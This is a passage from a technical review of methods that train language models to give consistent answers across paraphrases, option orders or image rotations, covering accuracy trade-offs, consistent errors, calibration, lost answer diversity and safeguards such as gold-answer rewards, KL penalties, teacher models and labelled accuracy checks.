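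If the filtering explanation is right, accuracy should rise most when different wordings retrieve different documents, because the model can then discard claims that only one set of documents supports. Hamman and colleagues grouped the Natural Questions items by how much the retrieved documents overlapped. Agreement rose from 41.5% to 55.2% for the 31% of items with the least overlap, and from 64.9% to 67.5% for the 24% with the most. They don't report accuracy for these groups, but accuracy over the whole dataset did not rise, so most of the added agreement can't have come from corrected errors.

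Filtering can also remove correct answers when the most common answer is wrong. If the training works by filtering, accuracy should rise on questions where the correct answer was already the most common one across wordings, and fall where a wrong answer was. There is no reason to expect augmentation to cause the same pattern of losses. Researchers could check by sorting the test questions into these two groups before training and scoring each group separately afterwards.

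A third possibility is that training only makes answers less random and more uniform in format. Two control runs would help isolate this effect. One would reward a rollout for matching other rollouts from the same wording, which reduces randomness without comparing wordings. The other would keep all the paraphrases but compare each rollout with answers to an unrelated question, which removes any useful information from the reward. If accuracy rose as much in these runs as with PS-GRPO, neither of Hamman and colleagues' explanations would be needed to account for the extra gain from agreement.

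### Training towards a consensus without reinforcement learning

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) uses supervised learning to train models towards a consensus on classification tasks, where the model chooses from a fixed list of labels. The method puts each question into 4 to 15 prompt templates and records the model's preferred label under each. If more than half of the templates lead to the same label, that label becomes the pseudo-label for all of them. If no label has a majority, the method skips the question. A second loss pulls the model's output under templates where it is less confident or departs from the majority towards its output under the majority templates where it is most confident.

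Flip-Flop Consistency can correct some disagreements that PS-GRPO can't. For example, if a model always answers Canberra to two wordings of a question and always Sydney to a third, the method would use Canberra as the pseudo-label and train the model towards it on the third wording, even though the model never gives that answer there. If two of the wordings produced Sydney instead, the method would train the model towards that wrong answer in the same way.

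On average over 11 datasets, Qwen2.5-3B's agreement between templates rose by 11.6 points, and its F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, rose by 8.9 points. These changes varied widely between datasets.

| Model and task | F1 | Agreement between templates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HellaSwag (choosing the best ending) | 35.4 → 70.3 | 50.9 → 77.0 |
| Qwen, ANLI R1 (whether one text follows from another) | 39.2 → 58.4 | 52.3 → 78.9 |
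| Llama-3.2-3B, ANLI R1 | 32.3 → 36.4 | 48.1 → 73.5 |
| Qwen, WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 42.4 → 41.7 | 74.3 → 75.2 |
| Qwen, WiC (whether a word has the same sense twice) | 11.5 → 10.0 | 85.0 → 87.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, WiC | 35.4 → 29.8 | 59.5 → 65.1 |

On ANLI R1, agreement rose by about 26 points for both models, but F1 rose by 19 points for Qwen and only four for Llama. On WiC, both models became more consistent and less accurate. Consistency can be misleading. Before training, 85% of Qwen's answer pairs on WiC agreed, but its F1 was only 11.5, probably because it gave nearly every question the same label. Hejabi and colleagues checked the pseudo-labels against gold labels and found them least reliable on WSC, WiC and CB, the three datasets on which Qwen gained little or nothing.

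Most of the benefit came from the majority vote. Training on the majority label alone raised Qwen's F1 by 8.4 points and agreement by 11.7, almost as much as the full method. An older method that makes the outputs for different wordings more similar, without choosing a majority label, raised F1 by 1.4 points and slightly reduced agreement. The vote used no gold labels, but Hejabi and colleagues used F1 on a separate labelled set to decide which version of each model to keep. This would have helped them avoid keeping a collapsed model, but a developer with no labels could not do it.

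Supervised training on paraphrases can also move consistency and accuracy in opposite directions. When Choi fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, it became more consistent but less accurate in mathematics. Mistral-7B became more accurate, rising from 34.4% to 40.5%, but slightly less consistent, with the average standard deviation across wordings rising from 0.15 to 0.16. A weak model can look consistent because it gets most questions wrong however they are worded, and become less consistent as it starts to get some right.

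### Whether a consistent error is better than an inconsistent one

Hamman and colleagues accept that PS-GRPO can produce answers that are consistent but wrong. They argue that even then, "consistency is preferable to being both inconsistent and wrong", because inconsistent errors are less predictable and contradict each other.

Consistent errors can be easier to correct. If a bank's assistant gives every customer the same wrong fee, the bank can find the error once, correct it and contact everyone who asked. Consistent errors are also easier to find by testing against gold answers. A developer who tests one wording of each question will find every error that occurs under all wordings, but will miss an error that occurs under one wording in five about 80% of the time.

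However, the argument covers only cases where the inconsistent answers would all be wrong too. An inconsistent model is often right under some wordings, and a consistent error would lose those correct answers. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 answered 24% of the SimpleQA questions correctly in at least one wording but not in all.

Suppose 1,000 customers ask a bank's assistant about the deadline for disputing a charge, and it gives the wrong date under 60% of wordings, misleading about 600 customers. If agreement training makes it always give its most common answer, it misleads all 1,000. On another question, where it is wrong under 40% of wordings, the same training reduces the number misled from 400 to none. Average accuracy over the two questions stays at 50%, but the errors are now concentrated on one question, which is better if somebody checks the answers and worse if nobody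 does.

The PS-GRPO results suggest that shared errors became more common. Two answers that agree are either both right or both wrong, and the share of pairs that are both right can't exceed the model's accuracy. The share of pairs that agree on a wrong answer is therefore at least the agreement rate minus the accuracy. For Llama on MuSiQue, using the looser measure of accuracy, that minimum rose from 36% before training to 47% afterwards. The share before training could have been at most 48%, which was the agreement rate then. Accuracy on MuSiQue doubled, but the model also seems to have started repeating the same wrong answer in cases where its wrong answers used to differ.

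The gap between agreement and accuracy widened in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, even though this training included gold answers. The exception was Qwen on TriviaQA, where the gap narrowed from 15 to 14 points with both rewards but grew to 20 with agreement alone. These gaps are rough estimates, because Hamman and colleagues measured accuracy on the original questions and agreement on the paraphrases, and a correct answer may not contain the gold answer word for word.

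### Disagreement as a warning sign

Disagreement between answers is useful because it can reveal an error without a gold answer. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), is a measure of it. A program samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

$$SE = -\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability of the meaning $c$. A high value means that the model's answers vary in content, which suggests that it may be making them up.

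Suppose a model gives one wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and four other wrong answers 10% of the time each, for a semantic entropy of 1.23. On a second question, it gives the correct answer 95% of the time and one other answer 5% of the time, for an entropy of 0.20. A company could send high-entropy questions like the first to a human. If agreement training succeeds, the model gives the same answer to each question every time, so both entropies fall to 0 and the company can no longer use entropy to tell the questions apart.

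Hamman and colleagues mention semantic entropy in support of their reward, because both rely on hallucinations varying more than correct answers. Semantic entropy detects errors by measuring this variation without changing the model, but training on the reward removes the variation. A developer who wants to use both could measure semantic entropy with a copy of the model saved before training, but would then have to run a second model.

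Consistent errors already escape many detectors without any agreement training. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied errors that a model repeats across random samples of its answers to the same prompt. As models grew larger, inconsistent errors became much rarer, but these repeated errors stayed about as common or became more so. All four types of detection method it tested had significant difficulty with them. Adding evidence from a second language model's internal activations improved detection, because different models often make different consistent errors. Agreement training would add more consistent errors, which are the hardest kind to detect.

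People also use inconsistency as a warning. Hamman and colleagues write that inconsistent outputs can erode trust, citing Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). But in that study's experiment, people relied less on incorrect answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies, and some loss of trust is desirable when an answer is wrong.

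The inconsistencies in that experiment were within a single response, where readers could see them. Inconsistencies across paraphrases appear in separate responses, so someone who asks a question only once doesn't see them and loses no warning when agreement training reduces them. The training does affect people who rephrase a question to check the answer, and colleagues or customers who compare the answers they were given. A contradiction might have prompted these people to look elsewhere, but after training they may take the repeated answer as confirmation.

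### Whether agreement training makes models overconfident

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Agreement training could worsen calibration. If a model settles on one answer to each question, its confidence estimated from repeated samples will be 100% for every question. If 70% of those answers are right, the estimate is 30 points too high on average.

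Little direct evidence shows how large the effect is in practice. Hejabi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate calibration or whether their models abstained when they should, and Hamman and colleagues report no calibration results. The closest measurements come from mathematics, where Wilson and colleagues and *From the Inside Out* found that training on majority votes made a model's sampled answers agree more often without a matching rise in accuracy. If confidence means the share of samples that agree, those models became overconfident.

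Training on verified answers has a similar effect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports severe overconfidence after reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, and argues that the objective itself causes this. Expected reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on rewarded answers, so training pushes it towards certainty. Because the model's outputs change smoothly with its input, that certainty can extend to similar questions that it gets wrong.

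An agreement reward pushes a model towards certainty in the same way, but without checking whether the answer is right, so calibration is likely to be at least as bad. Researchers could easily test this directly by comparing a model's stated or sampled confidence with its accuracy before and after PS-GRPO, using questions that have gold answers. They could then do the same for a model trained only on gold answers.

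### Questions with several correct answers

When a question has several correct answers, agreement training can eliminate most of them without lowering accuracy. Suppose a prompt asks for a country that borders Albania, and the model answers Greece 50% of the time, Kosovo 30% and Montenegro 20%. All three are correct. An agreement reward makes Greece more common because that answer matches other rollouts most often. Accuracy stays at 100%, but the model stops naming Kosovo and Montenegro.

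In *MS-TTRL*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this loss for majority voting on a single wording. Each of their problems has a known set of valid solutions, such as all the three-dimensional structures that fit the available evidence. Recovery rate is the average share of a problem's valid solutions that a model finds in a fixed number of attempts. The first three rows are for Qwen3-8B and the last is for Qwen3-1.7B.

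| Task | Majority vote | MS-TTRL | Trained with correctness labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal discovery | 36.9% | 61.7% | 65.2% |
| 3D structures | 9.1% | 57.1% | 54.5% |
| Boolean expressions | 26.0% | 48.0% | 46.5% |
| MACE-Math (mathematics) | 34.4% | 44.3% | 68.2% |

On the 3D task, two Qwen3 models of different sizes both had a recovery rate of 9.07% after majority-vote training, with no variation over five random seeds. This would happen if each model always gave only one valid solution per problem. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that accuracy was close to perfect in several of the 3D runs, so a developer who monitored only accuracy and agreement would have thought the model was excellent.

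Their remedy, MS-TTRL, stops using frequency as evidence of correctness. The model checks each distinct answer several times by working backwards from it to see whether it fits the problem. If the answer passes often enough, the program accepts it as correct and gives it the reward

$$\lambda + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{G}{n}$$

where $G$ is the number of rollouts, $n$ is how many of them gave that answer, and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. With 16 rollouts and $\lambda = 0.5$, an accepted answer that appears once earns 8.5, while one that appears 12 times earns 1.17. Answers with a middling pass rate earn that rate as their reward, and rejected answers earn nothing.

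This reverses the preference for common answers, but it relies on the model's ability to check its own work. If the model accepts a rare wrong answer, the program rewards that answer heavily and doesn't recheck what the model accepted or rejected. On MACE-Math, MS-TTRL recovered more solutions than training with majority voting but fewer than the untrained model, so both kinds of training without labels reduced the variety of correct answers.

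Zhang, Xu and colleagues did not test paraphrases, but PS-GRPO also rewards an answer more when it is common under other wordings. The lost variety does little harm to a bank that wants to give every customer the same valid instructions, but it matters more to a doctor looking for possible diagnoses or a scientist looking for hypotheses. Asking for every possibility in one reply would help, because the rollouts could then agree on a complete list. However, a reply would still earn more reward by leaving out any item that few other rollouts mention.

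## Safeguards that tie agreement to correctness

An agreement reward is the same whether the model's consistent answer is right or wrong, so any safeguard has to use something besides agreement. Gold answers for every training question give the best protection but are the most expensive to collect. Developers without them can keep the model close to its starting point, use a more stable copy of it to produce the votes that set the reward, or give some votes more weight than others. They can also label a small set of questions to check whether accuracy is falling.

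### Adding a reward for correctness, or requiring it

Developers can combine gold answers with an agreement reward in two ways. An additive reward gives separate credit for being correct and for agreeing, as in PS-GRPO when gold answers are available. A correctness gate gives credit for agreement only when the answers are also correct.

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used an additive reward in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*. Models answering multiple-choice questions often favour the first option or a particular letter. The method, PA-GRPO, shows the model the same options in several orders and rewards it for choosing the same content each time. Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) used a gate in *Consistency as Inductive Bias*. Their method, ConsistRoll, trains models that answer questions about images, pairing each image with a rotated copy.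 Neither method uses paraphrases, but the problem is the same, because reordering the options or rotating the image should not change the correct answer.

PA-GRPO's reward, apart from small terms for length and format, is

$$r = r_{\text{acc}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{con}}$$

where $r_{\text{acc}}$ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. On four-option questions, $r_{\text{con}}$ is +1 if the rollout chose the most common answer across all the orders and −1 otherwise. If two answers tie for most common, every rollout gets −1. The default weight $\lambda$ is 1.

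ConsistRoll samples equal numbers of rollouts for the original image (view 0) and the rotated one (view 1) and pairs them off. If $a_{v,i}$ is the answer of rollout $i$ for view $v$, and $y$ is the gold answer, the reward is

$$r_{v,i} = \mathbb{I}[a_{v,i} = y] + \lambda\,\mathbb{I}[a_{0,i} = a_{1,i} = y]$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$. The table puts both methods on a scale that starts at 0, which doesn't affect PA-GRPO's advantages.

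| Rollout | Additive (PA-GRPO) | Gated (ConsistRoll) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and agrees | 2 | 1.5 |
| Correct but disagrees | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but agrees | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and disagrees | 0 | 0 |

Under the additive reward, a wrong answer that agrees gets the same reward as a correct answer that doesn't. Suppose that 10 of 20 rollouts give the same wrong answer, six are correct, and four give other wrong answers. Each rollout with the correct answer or the common wrong one gets an advantage of +0.5, while each of the other four gets −2. Using the gold answers this way removes the less common errors but doesn't favor the correct answer over the common wrong one. With the gate, if no two correct rollouts are paired, each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.53 and each wrong one gets −0.65.

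In an additive reward, a lone correct answer earns more than a popular wrong one if $\lambda$, the weight on agreement, is below 1. Above 1 it earns less, so training can favour an error even though the program has the correct answer. When Zheng and colleagues doubled $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 for Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell on all seven of their tests, by 0.3 to 1.5 points.

### What the additive reward achieved

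PA-GRPO also computes advantages differently. Like ConsistRoll and unlike PS-GRPO, it puts all versions of a question into one group. If every rollout is correct for one version and wrong for the other, the wrong ones therefore get a negative advantage. Although the group contains no correct rollout for the second version, this makes the wrong answer to that version less likely, so later sampling may produce a correct one.

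Zheng and colleagues evaluated the two changes separately on Llama-3.1-8B, using seven tests. In four, the model judges which of two texts is better, and the other three are multiple-choice exams. The table gives simple averages over all seven.

| Training | Accuracy | Consistency across orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 43.6% |
| GRPO with gold answers | 66.1% | 74.9% |
| Plus agreement reward | 65.9% | 76.0% |
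| Plus shared group | 66.7% | 76.2% |
| Plus both (PA-GRPO) | 68.7% | 78.3% |

Rewarding correct answers produced most of the improvement, even in consistency. The agreement reward alone added one point of consistency and slightly lowered accuracy on five of the seven tests. With both the agreement reward and the shared group, accuracy was 2.6 points higher than with gold answers alone, but about half of that gain came from JudgeBench. On JudgeBench, the larger Qwen3-32B was one point more consistent but two points less accurate than with ordinary GRPO.

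Reordering options is also an easier case than paraphrasing, because a program can shuffle them without changing the question's meaning. A faulty paraphrase can make the gold answer wrong, and neither an additive reward nor a gate would detect the error.

### How labels repaired the medical model

The medical model that collapsed to "Yes" recovered when Sadanandan and Behzadan added the correct answers to its loss. They kept the agreement loss and added a cross-entropy term, which grows as the model gives the correct answer less probability:

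$$L = L_{\text{agreement}} + \lambda\,\big[-\ln P(y) - \ln P'(y)\big]$$

Here $P(y)$ and $P'(y)$ are the probabilities of the correct answer under the two wordings, and $\lambda$ is 1.

The pleural effusion example shows why this stops the collapse. Raising both log-odds of "Yes" by 5 reduced the agreement loss by about 3. On an image where the correct answer is "No", the same shift would raise the cross-entropy term from 9.2 to 18.1, an increase about three times the reduction in agreement loss.

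Researchers trained a small set of added weights, about 0.1% of the model's size, on 500 labelled question pairs. The results come from two collections of chest X-rays, only the first of which supplied training data.

| Test | Answers that changed with wording | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, 158 questions | 14.6% → 4.4% | 84.2% → 82.3% |
| PadChest, 250 questions | 13.6% → 7.8% | 66.4% → 69.4% |

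Accuracy on the first test fell by only three questions, which is not statistically significant, but a test of that size could easily miss a real loss of several points. Sadanandan and Behzadan compared the combined loss with agreement alone but not with cross-entropy alone, so the labels may account for much of the gain in consistency, as they did for PA-GRPO.

This loss is also additive and has the same weak point at $\lambda = 1$. If the model gives the correct answer a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ under one wording and $1-\varepsilon$ under the other, the total loss is about $(1+\lambda)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. If it gives the correct answer probability $\varepsilon$ under both, the loss is $2\lambda\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. The two are equal at $\lambda = 1$. For smaller weights, the loss is lower when the model is confidently wrong under both wordings than when it is right under only one,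 though it is still lowest when the model is right under both. This analysis fits Sadanandan and Behzadan's preliminary finding that lower weights risked a partial collapse, while higher ones reduced the gain in consistency.

### What the gate achieved

With a gate, giving the correct answer more often always increases the expected reward. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities of a correct answer for the two views, Zou and colleagues show that the average reward is

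$$J = \tfrac12(p_0 + p_1) + \lambda\,p_0\,p_1$$

which rises with either probability, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The bonus is also larger when the model does well on the other view, so the gate adds most on questions the model can already solve. If every rollout is wrong, they all earn 0 and training changes nothing. A gate therefore avoids reinforcing a shared error but can't correct one that the model never departs from.

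Zou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that accepts images, mainly on geometry problems. Their overall score combines results on mathematics, logic, general questions about images and a test for hallucinations.

| Training | Overall score |
|---|---|
| GRPO with gold answers | 54.91 |
| Paired views, no bonus | 55.35 |
| Bonus of 0.1 | 56.34 |
| Bonus of 0.3 | 56.38 |
| Bonus of 0.5 (default) | 57.45 |
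| Bonus of 0.7 | 56.10 |
| Bonus of 1.0 | 55.98 |

Rotated images alone added less than half a point, so most of the gain comes from the bonus. The result at the default bonus setting probably overstates that gain, because scores at the neighboring settings are more than a point lower and the settings were compared on the same benchmarks used for the main results. Averaged over all the bonus settings tested, the improvement over paired views without a bonus is about one point.

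The ConsistRoll paper also measured stability directly, on 754 geometry problems with a smaller model. After ordinary GRPO, rotating the image turned 65 correct answers into wrong ones and 55 wrong answers into correct ones. After ConsistRoll, the numbers were 43 and 51. ConsistRoll therefore had 22 fewer harmful changes but only 4 fewer helpful ones, a selective effect that an agreement reward without a gate cannot produce.

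A gate for paraphrases would need only a different source of paired prompts. It would work best for questions with short answers that a program can check. For long answers, a judge model would have to grade both replies for correctness, and a vague reply that it marked correct could earn the bonus.

### Keeping the model near its starting point

The KL penalty is the simplest safeguard when there are no gold answers. Hamman and colleagues set its weight $\beta$ to 0.05 for long answers, where agreement was the only reward, and to 0 for short answers, where the reward included a gold-answer term. They advise other developers to do the same, and to adjust $\beta$ using a small held-out set that a judge model scores for accuracy. They warn against using the training reward to choose $\beta$, because a weaker penalty always makes that reward higher. They recommend raising $\beta$ if signs of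 collapse appear during training.

They varied the similarity function, the number of comparisons, the number of documents and the sampling method, but they report no sweep of $\beta$. Without a long-answer run at $\beta = 0$, we can't tell whether the penalty prevented a collapse or none would have happened anyway. Their short-answer run, which used agreement alone and apparently had no penalty, didn't collapse either.

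A KL penalty can't correct an error that the starting model already prefers. If a wrong answer gets more reward than the correct one, the best policy under the penalty has higher odds of giving the wrong answer over the correct one than the starting model did, whatever the value of $\beta$. A very strong penalty only keeps these odds close to their starting value.

A strong penalty also limits useful changes. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the correct one 40%, and the majority answer earns a reward of 1. To keep the correct answer from falling below 30%, $\beta$ would need to be about 2.3, or 45 times the value Hamman and colleagues used. On a question where the correct answer starts at 60%, the same penalty would stop it from rising above 70%.

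### Taking votes from a slowly changing teacher

In ordinary majority voting, the model that earns the reward also casts the votes. A habit such as answering "0" can then win more votes as it spreads. Co-rewarding-II breaks this loop by taking the votes from a second copy of the model, called the teacher. After each training step, the program moves the teacher's parameters slightly towards those of the policy:

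$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{policy}}$$

Zhang and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. At 0.99, the teacher would take about 69 steps to move halfway to a fixed policy, and at 0.9999 it would take almost 7,000. If the policy starts answering "0", the teacher's votes still go to other answers for some time, so "0" earns no reward. The teacher is the reference model that GRPO already keeps for the KL penalty, so it takes no extra memory, but it must generate eight rollouts of its own per question.

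Co-rewarding-III adds paraphrases. The teacher's votes on the rephrased question produce the pseudo-label for the original, and vice versa. The next table shows results after training on DAPO-14k, the dataset on which Co-rewarding-I had collapsed.

| Model and test | Majority vote | Co-rewarding-I | Co-rewarding-II | Co-rewarding-III | Gold answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 78.6% | 78.4% | 80.6% | 81.6% | 86.6% |
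| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 73.4% | 73.8% | 77.8% | 79.2% | 83.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | 42.8% | 46.0% | 49.8% | 48.6% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 64.1% | 75.9% | 91.9% | 90.5% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 11.3% | 11.9% | 16.4% | 17.7% | 24.6% |

Co-rewarding-II stayed stable on both training sets and beat the other methods by a large margin where they collapsed. On the MATH training set, where Co-rewarding-I was already stable, the three versions finished within two points of each other on MATH500. The teacher therefore seems to help mainly by letting training continue without collapse. Adding paraphrases to Co-rewarding-II changed MATH500 scores by −1.2 to +1.8 points across the six combinations of model and training set, which is too little to show that a second wording still matters once the votes are stable.

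The teacher also has to improve. When Zhang and colleagues froze it, the accuracy of its pseudo-labels barely changed, and Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K fell from 94.0% to 88.4%. With updates, the labels became steadily more accurate.

A teacher that starts as a copy of the policy initially makes the same systematic errors. If most of its rollouts give the same wrong answer, it labels that answer correct. The policy then learns the error, and later updates move the teacher towards that policy. This may partly explain why training on gold answers still scored five to eight points higher with the Qwen models on MATH500 and AIME.

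### Weighting votes by confidence and reasoning

A majority vote counts only the final answer of each rollout. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) also uses the model's confidence and the similarity of its reasoning, so a correct minority answer can sometimes win. The method uses only one wording of each prompt and needs no labels or second model.

The program samples 64 rollouts and links those with the same final answer. A link is stronger if the two rollouts use similar runs of characters in their reasoning and the model gave the words in both a high average probability. It then applies the equation from evolutionary biology that also describes how agreement training spreads an answer. Every rollout starts with equal weight, those with strong links gain weight, and the answer with the most weight at the end becomes the pseudo-label.

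Suppose $n$ correct rollouts compete with a larger group of $m$ that share a wrong answer. The correct group wins if

$$\frac{c_{\text{correct}}}{c_{\text{wrong}}} > \frac{m-1}{n-1}\; e^{-\delta/\tau}$$

where $c$ is the strength of the links within a group before the program adjusts for confidence. The confidence gap $\delta$ is how much higher the average log-probability per token is in the correct group, and $\tau$ is 0.25. With eight correct rollouts against 24 wrong ones and no confidence gap, the correct group's links would have to be 3.3 times as strong. That can't happen, because with Mehrish and Vascon's settings the strongest possible link is only about 1.8 times the weakest. The gap they measured multiplies the threshold by about 0.29, which brings it just below 1, so the correct minority can win.

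The result therefore depends mostly on confidence, which can mislead. If the eight rollouts were wrong and the 24 correct, the same confidence gap would overturn a correct vote. Mehrish and Vascon accept that the method fails when the model is systematically overconfident in wrong answers. Agreement training could make this failure more common, since it raises the model's confidence in whichever answer wins.

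The tests covered seven models and six sets of questions, and the models trained on each set without its answers. On average, CoRE raised accuracy by 21.7 points over the untrained model, compared with 20.4 for majority voting. CoRE did better than majority voting in 27 of the 42 combinations of model and question set, tied in two and did worse in 13. The table includes some of the largest differences in both directions.

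| Model and test | Untrained | Majority vote | Vote weighted by confidence | CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, hardest MATH500 level | 17.5% | 50.7% | 51.2% | 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPQA | 22.6% | 27.9% | 32.5% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 23.5% | 21.2% | 36.2% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, all of MATH500 | 82.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 10.9% | 42.0% | 38.8% | 37.4% |

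The gains were most reliable on the two hardest levels of MATH500, where CoRE beat the vote in 13 of 14 cases. On the full set, CoRE did slightly worse than the vote for six of the seven models. This is roughly what the formula predicts, because the correct answer is more often in the minority on hard questions than on easy ones, which gives CoRE more chances to recover it and fewer chances to overturn a correct majority. In the three cases that Mehrish and Vascon plotted, CoRE also reached the vote's final accuracy in 54 to 70% fewer training steps.

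### Ignoring weak votes, and asking another model

Another option is to train less on questions where the vote is weak. The program has to shrink the update itself, because GRPO's normalization cancels any equal scaling of a question's rewards. CoRE multiplies each question's loss by a score for how similar the reasoning is within the winning group. But that score hardly depends on how many rollouts are in the group. If the reasoning is equally similar, a winning group of eight out of 64 rollouts gets 89% of the weight of a unanimous one.

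A stricter safeguard is to train only on questions where the most common answer receives a minimum share of the vote. Flip-Flop Consistency, for example, skips any question on which no label has a majority. This removes many scattered guesses but can keep the worst errors. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 70% of the time on most questions and repeats a misconception 80% of the time on a few. A rule that requires 75% agreement would discard the questions the model usually gets right and train only on the misconceptions. A threshold helps only if wrong majorities are usually smaller than correct ones, and a developer needs some gold answers to check this.

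A separately trained model from a different family can provide evidence of correctness that the first model's votes can't. Suppose model A's majority answer is right on 80% of questions and model B's on 60%. If their errors are independent, and their answers match a quarter of the time when both are wrong, the models agree on half of the questions and are right on 96% of those. A developer could train only on the questions where they agree.

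Shared misconceptions quickly reduce the benefit. If both models give the same wrong answer to 10% of the questions because they learned it from similar web pages, and their other errors are independent, only 83% of the agreed answers are correct. That is hardly better than model A alone. *Too Consistent to Detect* found that different models often repeat different errors, which is encouraging, but that finding concerns detecting errors. Training two models on each other's votes could make their errors more alike. Freezing the second model would avoid that, but it would not improve along with the first.

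### Checking accuracy on a small labelled set

Every method that works without gold answers can fail on an error the model makes consistently, so developers still need to measure accuracy during training. Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 labelled problems for this, but a much smaller set is enough to catch a complete collapse like Qwen3-4B's. A developer could test the model on 20 questions like those in MATH500 and stop training if it got five or fewer right. A model still at its pre-collapse accuracy of 73% would score that low by chance about once in 100,000 checks.

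Detecting a smaller loss in accuracy takes many more labeled questions. The next table shows roughly how many a developer needs for an 80% chance of detecting a loss, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It assumes that the developer tests the same questions before and after training, and that training corrects the answers to 5% of them while making enough other answers wrong to produce the net loss.

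| Net loss of accuracy | Labelled questions needed |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 45 |
| 10 points | 120 |
| 5 points | 370 |
| 2 points | 1,850 |

These numbers apply to a single check. A developer who tests 20 times during training, each time with a 5% risk, could have up to a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the checks were independent. Before stopping training, the developer can check an alarm against a second labelled set. The final evaluation also needs separate questions, because choosing the checkpoint that scores best on one set inflates its score on that set.

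The questions should resemble the training data and include some that the model usually got wrong before training. Otherwise, gains on easy questions can hide misconceptions that training has reinforced on hard ones. Scoring easy and hard questions separately would reveal this, but each group then needs enough questions for a reliable score.

Stopping early preserves what the model has learned but gives up further progress of the kind that Co-rewarding-II made on DAPO-14k.

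For long answers, Hamman and colleagues suggest that a judge model score the held-out set. This reduces the need for human labels but makes losses in accuracy harder to see. If the judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, a 10-point drop in accuracy appears as a 7-point drop in the judge's score. The larger danger is that training changes the kinds of errors the model makes. Suppose accuracy falls from 70% to 60% while the answers become vaguer, and the judge now accepts 40% of the wrong ones. The judge's score then rises from 69% to 70%. People should therefore grade a sample of answers from before and after training to check whether the judge's mistakes have changed.

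Monitoring and training compete for the same labelling budget, but they can require similar numbers of labels. Sadanandan and Behzadan repaired their model with 500 labelled pairs, not many more than the 370 questions needed to detect a five-point loss in accuracy. A developer who can afford a serious accuracy check may also be able to include some gold answers in the reward.
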